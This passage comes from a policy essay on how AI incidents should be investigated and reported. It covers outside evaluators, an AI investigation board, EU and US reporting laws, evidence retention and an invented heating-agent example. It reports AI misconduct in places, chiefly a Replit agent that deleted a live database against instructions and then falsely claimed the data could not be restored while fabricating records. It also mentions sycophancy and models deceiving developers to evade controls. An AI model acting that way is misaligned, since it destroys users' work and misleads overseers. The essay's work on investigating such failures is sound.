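| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training data | Search it and, for the deepest inquiries, retrain without parts of it | Out of scope | Not announced |
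| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |

A company that has to give its records to someone else has a good reason to check them again first. Anthropic's agreement with METR helped before METR had published anything, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to send to METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

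METR's results do not appear to be public. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended on November 4, though Anthropic has said that METR can have as much time as it needs. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, included no report on these incidents as of November 5. This is weak evidence, because the list also leaves out the August report on OpenAI.

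In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

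Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a different subject, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from a smaller METR project, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it had the right to veto the review. The reviewers worked only from the Risk Report.

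Investigators with deeper access can reach a better-informed conclusion, but readers may be less able to check it. This will often be a problem after a failure, because details of how a company trained its model are both commercially valuable and a likely place to find the cause.

### Four ways to run an inquiry

If a company does not invite outside investigators, either it investigates the failure itself or a public body or court forces it to cooperate.

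| Arrangement | Evidence | Independence | Speed | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Everything the company holds | None | Weeks | Staff may talk freely, but the company decides what to publish |
| Invited outsiders | What the company agrees to share | Partial | Weeks or months | Staff can be open, but investigators may soften criticism |
| Standing public investigator | What the law allows it to demand | Strong towards the company, weaker towards the government | A year or more | Good if the law limits other uses of testimony |
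| Discovery in court | Relevant records that the other side requests | Each side argues its own case | Often years | People answer under oath, with lawyers advising them |

An internal review establishes basic facts fastest, but speed is less helpful for finding causes. Anthropic says its July account was mistaken partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A public investigator could follow the NTSB and publish the facts before it determines the causes.

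Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. It can uncover what an internal review might leave out, such as an email in which an engineer warned about the fault. Parents in California, for example, are suing OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged and validated harmful ideas over several months. Emails could show what the company knew about such conversations, but they would be much less useful for explaining why the model replied as it did.

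Answering that question usually takes an experiment, but discovery mainly produces records that already exist. A company facing a lawsuit also has little reason to run replays that could strengthen the case against it. If the two sides settle, the public may never see the evidence. State governments can demand records without waiting for a trial. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, over the safety of its users in June 2026. But a subpoena for documents also produces mainly existing records, so it usually can't answer the question unless the investigator can also run the model.

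Politicians have achieved less by writing letters. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs of its July incidents. According to The Next Web (2026), Congress sent 23 questions and received a partial answer.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body modeled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The body they propose could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

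An investigating body would be hard to staff. Few people know how to investigate a large model's behaviour, and AI companies and well-funded nonprofits compete for them. METR, one such nonprofit, says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The NTSB borrows expertise from the companies involved in an accident. An aircraft's manufacturer and its operator have different interests, so each has a reason to correct the other. But after an AI failure, the developer may be the only party that understands the model.

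The victim's records can sometimes provide a check. Hugging Face published its own analysis, which identified about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. It also reported that it had cut off the agents' access on July 13, and METR found that the transcripts were consistent with that date. A patient who receives a false confirmation from a clinic's AI system has no comparable records.

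Companies will also object that an investigation could expose trade secrets or teach people how to attack other systems. Arnold and Llerena would give legal protection to some confidential information, but investigators would still have to keep it secure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for the most sensitive projects. Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A board that held several companies' models would be a more attractive target. It could reduce the risk by running its experiments on the developer's own computers.

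A board can publish useful evidence without revealing trade secrets, as Anthropic did when it published the results of its Opus 4.7 replays. Evidence about training would be harder to publish, so a board could have a second group of experts check the confidential material and state publicly whether they agree with the board's conclusion.

Jurisdiction would also be awkward. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, several attorneys general took an interest, and a Senate inquiry followed. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving one agency priority to avoid duplicate investigations. Some overlap is workable, since the NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating Waymo's school bus incidents, the NTSB to find causes and NHTSA to decide whether the company must fix a defect. International cases are harder. In aviation, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation,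 but an AI agent can run on servers in one country and do harm in several others.

A board would also have to choose its cases. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency investigates every civil aviation accident but only significant events in other kinds of transport. In a single report in May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, and most would not justify months of investigation.

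A public board would not be free of political pressure either. The Trump administration removed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025 (Local 10, *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair*, 2025). A president who wanted to protect a favoured AI company could likewise remove a member of an AI board.

The Office of Representative Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* describes a more modest proposal, a bill from six House members of both parties. It would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits. An audit looks for weak safeguards in general and may never explain a particular failure. But accreditation could help with investigations if the government, rather than the developer, chose which accredited group investigates.

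A small board might be able to leave most of the technical work to others. It could decide which questions to ask, appoint outside experts to run the experiments, and order the developer to preserve the model and its records. At OpenAI, the same three researchers could then have investigated how the model was trained and why staff let the June test continue.

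## What should regulators require?

People investigating an AI failure depend on what the company was required to report, keep and hand over. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Separate rules cover self-driving vehicles.

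| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Must someone state a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Only that the system was linked to the harm, but the provider must then investigate |
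| EU code for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | 2 to 15 days, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report | Yes, a "root cause analysis" |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | No |
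| NHTSA's standing order | A crash with an automated driving system in use shortly before impact | 5 days for the most serious crashes, monthly for others | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government inspectors choose which incidents to investigate | None | Inspectors report what they find |

California defines reportable incidents narrowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals or alters a model's weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A report must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company can meet these requirements by describing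 the incident without explaining what caused it.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would be hard to fit into most of these categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the break-in to argue for stronger requirements to share information. OpenAI did inform the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not require one in the next.

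NHTSA's order has a different gap. It covers only crashes, so it doesn't apply when a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA therefore had to get its information about Waymo's violations in other ways.

The British law provides for inspectors, so it doesn't rely on companies to find causes. Much like accident investigators in aviation, the inspectors have the job of identifying and reducing the risks of automated vehicles, not establishing blame or liability. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

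### Does the main EU duty apply yet?

The reporting duty in *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has no practical effect yet. It covers only "high-risk" AI systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in another chapter. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments don't mention Article 73 among the postponed parts, so a lawyer could argue that the duty already applies, but it is hard to say which systems it covers until the classification rules take effect.

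Even after the new dates, Article 73 won't apply to systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It also won't apply to self-driving cars, because the EU regulates vehicle safety under separate laws. Under the amendments, software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health. The clinic's booking system is a borderline case, because most people would have considered it a convenience before the patient missed her scan.

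### A link is not an explanation

Article 73 requires only a shallow causal claim. A provider must report once it has established a link between its AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on this requirement (2025) uses the but-for test for direct causes. It also recognises indirect causes, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

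The but-for test determines whether an AI system was involved, and in the clinic's case it clearly was. The test doesn't show whether the clinic should repair the calendar, the model or the checker used in training. It can also be wrong about involvement. If the doctor would have misread the image without help, the AI system made no difference under the test, and a provider could argue that it has nothing to report. Yet the same error might harm the next patient, whose doctor would otherwise have read the image correctly.

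Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it "without delay", assess the risk and correct the problem. AI Investigations, an online guide for people who investigate AI incidents, points out that the article specifies no method for the investigation. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the article by August 2025, but the site still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

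The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. In a draft of the code, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, this analysis covered the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". That is close to a request for a causal explanation. But Ezell and colleagues observed at the time that the EU had not said how to do the analysis or what information to base it on. A company could write that an ambiguous prompt contributed, without checking whether a clear prompt would have prevented the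 failure.

The AI Office already has some power to demand more. Where one company builds both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the amended Act lets the office order the company to give access to the system, explain it, and keep any data needed to assess legal compliance. Penalties for refusing to cooperate can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But the Act doesn't define a sufficient explanation, so a regulator could use this power and still get an explanation no more detailed than a press release.

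In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents. According to the news reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The summary doesn't mention the Commission asking why the models behaved as they did, or how the companies know this.

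### Keep the evidence

Companies can't recover a deleted log, though they can write a better explanation later. Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from what companies should keep in case investigators request it.

| | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times |
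| System | Exact version of the model and the product, and settings such as temperature and random seed | Training methods and data, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name and version of each tool, and what it lets the agent do | Every action the agent attempted, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The change log would have saved work in several of the cases above, since updates introduced the faults behind Grok's posts, Claude Code's decline and the school bus recall. The random seed lets engineers repeat a sequence of random draws if the rest of the system behaves identically.

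Deciding how long to keep all this is harder. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that the companies will store nothing. At the clinic, a log of the false confirmation kept for 30 days would have been deleted before the patient had her scan, five weeks late. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as for agents that handle money. A regulator could base the period on how long the harm usually takes to appear, which might be a year for medical appointments.

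Storing the log for longer increases the risk to privacy, since it contains a patient's emails about her health. A clinic could encrypt its logs and open them only after an incident, but this wouldn't protect patients if someone stole the key.

The model itself also needs to be saved. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which costs perhaps $50 a month to store. Keeping the model running is harder. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 was in the compiler, and running the same weights with a different compiler would not have reproduced it. A preservation rule therefore has to cover the surrounding software and require a record of the hardware.

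Evidence can also disappear in the first hour after a failure. AI Investigations warns that stopping an agent may destroy the record of what it was doing. It advises responders to revoke the agent's passwords first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to shut it down only as a last resort. It also advises them not to start by asking the agent why it acted as it did. Article 73 usefully bars a provider, without first telling the authorities, from investigating in a way that alters the system and might affect later findings about the cause. This need not delay a repair, because engineers can save a copy of the system and fix the live version.

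Without such duties, failures in ordinary service may never be properly investigated. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. It then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, and fabricated records. AI Investigations has case files on this and two later incidents, and found no published investigation of any of them. In one of the later incidents, an agent deleted a researcher's emails. The usual explanation is that the software lost her instruction when it condensed the agent's notes, but this is her own reconstruction and nobody else has examined it.

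### Facts first, causes later

The laws in the table mostly set reporting deadlines by severity. Under Article 73, a provider gets 15 days for a serious injury but only two for a disrupted power grid. This makes sense for warnings, but it would be a bad way to set deadlines for explanations, because companies would have the least time to investigate the worst failures.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and the code requires updates every four weeks. A regulator could specify what each report must contain. The first would give the facts, the contrast, temporary protections and a list of possible causes, and the second would explain the failure. In the first report, the company could not announce a cause, or a comparison that favours its product, without publishing the evidence.

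The code's deadline for the final report is 60 days after the incident is resolved, which could be too early or too late. OpenAI resolved GPT-4o's flattery in about a day by restoring the old version, long before anyone could have retrained the model to find out which change was responsible. Other incidents might take years to resolve, and the final report would be delayed as well. Regulators would avoid both problems by requiring the report by a fixed date, such as twelve months after the incident, and a public reason for any extension.

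The later report should include how confident the company is in each causal claim and which explanations it rejected, with the evidence against them. Rejected explanations can help other companies avoid the same wrong guess. A regulator can check stated confidence over time. If a company says it is 90% sure that each of its fixes will last a year, about nine in ten should. One developer may have too few serious incidents for this check to be meaningful, but a regulator could pool reports from the whole industry.

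Regulators should also require companies to correct an explanation that proves wrong. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation voluntarily, but a less scrupulous company could have left it in place. Regulators could adapt a mechanism in the amended AI Act, which lets the AI Office close a case by making a company's promises binding, and reopen it if the facts change or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. To encourage honesty, regulators should penalize companies for leaving known errors uncorrected, but never for correcting them.

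### One failure, two reports

In an invented example, a housing association uses an AI agent to run the boilers in its blocks of flats. One January evening, the agent turns off a block's heating for a 20-minute safety check. The heating stays off all night, and an elderly tenant goes to hospital with hypothermia.

| | Day 15 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | Heating off from 22:10 to 09:05. One tenant in hospital. Engineers saved the logs, model and settings the next day. | As before, with one correction: the temperature sensor read 4°C too high. |
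| **Contrast** | The agent should have restarted the boiler at 22:30. | Unchanged. |
| **Cause** | Not yet known. | At 22:21 the agent condensed its notes and left out the restart. In replays from that point, it left the heating off 62 times in 100. With the missing line put back, it did so 3 times in 100. |
| **Other explanations** | A faulty sensor, a lost note, or a boiler that ignored the command. | With the sensor reading corrected, the heating stayed off 60 times in 100. The agent never sent the boiler a command. |
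| **Protection** | Staff restart every boiler by hand after a check. | A timer outside the AI system restarts each boiler after 30 minutes. The agent's notes now include a fixed list of unfinished tasks. |
| **Evidence that it works** | Staff sign a record of each restart. | Before: 6 long shutdowns in 400 checks. Since: none in 900. The timer had to step in twice. |
| **Confidence** | No causal claim. | High that the missing line mattered. Low on why the model omitted it. |
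| **What would prove this wrong** | Not applicable. | A boiler that stays off for over 30 minutes after a check. |

A regulator should accept the first report even though it explains nothing, because it preserves the evidence and protects the tenants. The regulator should reject a first report that blamed the sensor. Fixing the sensor made almost no difference in the replays, although it was faulty and a reader would find the explanation convincing. Even the later report can't rule out a small effect, because with 100 replays of each version, chance could hide a difference of ten percentage points.

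The figures for the missing line are much clearer. The excess risk ratio is (62 − 3)/62, or 0.95, so the omission was probably necessary for the failure. The 62% failure rate is far above the rate in service because every replay starts after the agent has lost the line.

To judge the fix, the regulator needs to know what a run of successes can prove. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives roughly

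$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 900 clean checks are good evidence that the rate is now below about 0.33%, compared with 1.5% before. The report counts checks and not months, since a quiet summer would prove nothing about heating.

The most informative part of that row is that the agent still failed to restart the heating twice in 900 checks, and the timer prevented harm both times. If the row omitted those failures, the association could conclude that the new list had worked every time. If engineers later removed the timer because nothing seemed to have gone wrong, tenants would be at risk again.

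### Should worse harm require a deeper explanation?

Few failures justify a year's work, so regulators need a way to decide how deeply each one should be investigated. The obvious rule is to scale depth to harm, requiring a description for minor failures, replays for serious ones, and a search of the training records when someone has died.

Scaling an inquiry to actual harm fails in several of the cases already described. Waymo's vehicles passed Austin's school buses many times without a collision, so the inquiry would have been shallow, even though the next violation could have killed a child. In Katy, Texas, a woman died, but a record of the accelerator pedal settled the main question about the software without any replays. The clinic harmed one patient, but dozens of hospitals may use the same model.

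Expected harm from a recurrence is a better guide. Suppose 40 hospitals each rebook 200 appointments a week, and the calendar returns a blank reply in 0.5% of cases. With the model confirming 73% of those, the number of false confirmations a week is

$$40 \times 200 \times 0.005 \times 0.73 \approx 29$$

If one in a hundred missed scans delays urgent treatment, about 15 patients a year will suffer serious harm. One missed scan would then justify a thorough investigation of the model. A single clinic that had written its own software might only need to repair it.

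This rule is partly circular, because nobody knows the failure rate before the investigation. A company would also be tempted to guess low. The regulator could set a provisional depth for the investigation from the first report, assume the worst about any number the company can't support, and reduce the depth if replays show that the failure is rare. Sidhu and colleagues raise the related question of whether the same failure in many places counts as one incident or many, which no rule has settled. When deciding how deep an investigation must go, the regulator should treat it as one incident and add all the harm together, because otherwise a model that does a little damage in each of ten thousand places might never reach the threshold.

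Regulators should be able to demand more effort from investigators when a failure causes more harm. But even when the harm is severe, investigators should be able to stop once they have enough evidence to explain the failure.

### Mechanism or proof of prevention?

In the heating report, nobody knows why the model left one line out of its notes. A *mechanistic explanation* would identify the computation inside the network that caused the omission. Should regulators require one?

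The best reason to require an explanation is that a fix that prevents a failure in tests may not prevent it elsewhere. A regulator who looked only at outcomes could not have distinguished Opus 5.5 from GPT-5.5 in the UK institute's scenarios, and would have missed the early warning in GPT-4o's toxic persona feature.

A legal requirement might also speed up the science. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required cuts of about 90% in some car emissions, which carmakers said they could not achieve. Within a few years they were fitting catalytic converters. If AI companies had to explain the internal cause of a serious failure before returning the model to service, they would spend much more on interpretability.

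Inspectors can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe, but nobody has an equally good way to check whether an account of a network's internals is right, since several circuits can fit the same behaviour. If regulators require companies to supply a mechanism for a failure, companies will supply one whether or not it is right. Officials who can't test it will have to accept whatever sounds plausible, which would be worse than letting a company admit that the mechanism is not known.

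Medicine offers a precedent for accepting proof that a measure prevents a failure, even if nobody can fully explain the failure. Regulators approve drugs on the results of trials, and doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still debate how it works. It would be cruel to withhold a treatment until someone had traced every step of its effect. It would likewise be odd to forbid a boiler timer because nobody understands the model it guards against.

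However, the comparison is imperfect because developers replace their models every few months, while lithium stays the same. A trial of one model provides little evidence about its successor, so evidence of prevention has to expire when the model changes. That evidence also covers only the product tested. The clinic can prove that its repaired calendar never returns a blank reply, but that doesn't help a bank that uses the same model with a different tool.

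The evidence a regulator requires should depend on where the fix is. If the company has put a barrier outside the model, such as a timer, it should prove that the barrier works whatever the model does, but it need not explain what inside the model caused the failure. If the company claims to have changed the model's own behaviour, it needs much more evidence, including tests in situations unlike the one where the system failed and, where the tools allow it, interventions on the model's activations. If it can provide neither kind of evidence, the regulator can restrict where the system operates. Waymo voluntarily restricted its own vehicles in this way when it kept them off roads that might flood.

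In every case, the company should still have to show what made a difference to the failure at some level, whether an input, an instruction, a component or a training change. Replaying the incident can often show this now. If a regulator accepted only proof that the failure will not recur, it would not know which other products might fail the same way.

If a model's failure could kill thousands of people, a year without recurrence is weak reassurance, and there may be no barrier outside the model strong enough to prevent that harm. The lack of a mechanistic explanation is then a good reason to keep the model out of service.

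### Liability, secrets, cost and box-ticking

Companies most readily object on grounds of liability. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, but act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whether this will hold in practice. Under the amended AI Act, however, information that the AI Office collects with its new powers may be used only for the Act's purposes. A legislature could go further and keep the causal analysis out of civil suits, as US law does with the NTSB's reports. Victims would reasonably object if this also hid the facts, so the protection should cover only the company's analysis. The underlying records should remain open to the court, and victims should still be able to obtain the logs and hire their own experts.

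Insurers may also give companies a reason to find the cause of a failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. It cites a project that pooled closed malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice, which helped reduce deaths sharply. But an insurer's interest is narrower than the public's, so it may stop investigating once it knows whether the policy covers the loss.

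Trade secrets are a weaker objection to causal reports than to open access, because replay results like those for Opus 4.7 reveal little proprietary information. If a cause lies in training, the company can give the regulator a confidential report and publish a shorter version, provided both name the same cause. Otherwise, the company could leave damaging causes out of the public version.

The replays in the heating report are affordable. If each of the 300 runs used 50,000 tokens at $10 per million, the total would be $150. Staff time would cost far more, and replays of a run with nearly 2,000 actions, like Mythos 5's, would be much more expensive. Regulators should not require a company to retrain a leading model to explain one failure.

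A small business has a different problem because it may not have the model. The housing association rents its agent and can't save the weights or choose the random seed. The AI Act will partly address this by requiring companies that supply models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give, but that requirement has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a customer would be wise to get a contract that requires the supplier to help with investigations.

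The last worry is **box-ticking**. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a form with fields for the information that the code requires. Forms make reports easier to compare, but they also make it easier to enter a phrase such as "human error" in place of an explanation.

Regulators can make empty answers harder to give by asking for test results that could have come out differently. Anyone can write "We reviewed our processes", but reporting "60 in 100 with the sensor corrected" requires running the test. Regulators also need to be able to check what they are told. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the capacity to verify them. For causal reports, checking could take fairly little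 work. The regulator picks one experiment from the report, without warning, and has its own staff rerun it on the saved model. If the housing association reported 3 in 100 and the rerun gives 40, the regulator should reject the explanation and reconsider whatever the association was allowed to do because of it.
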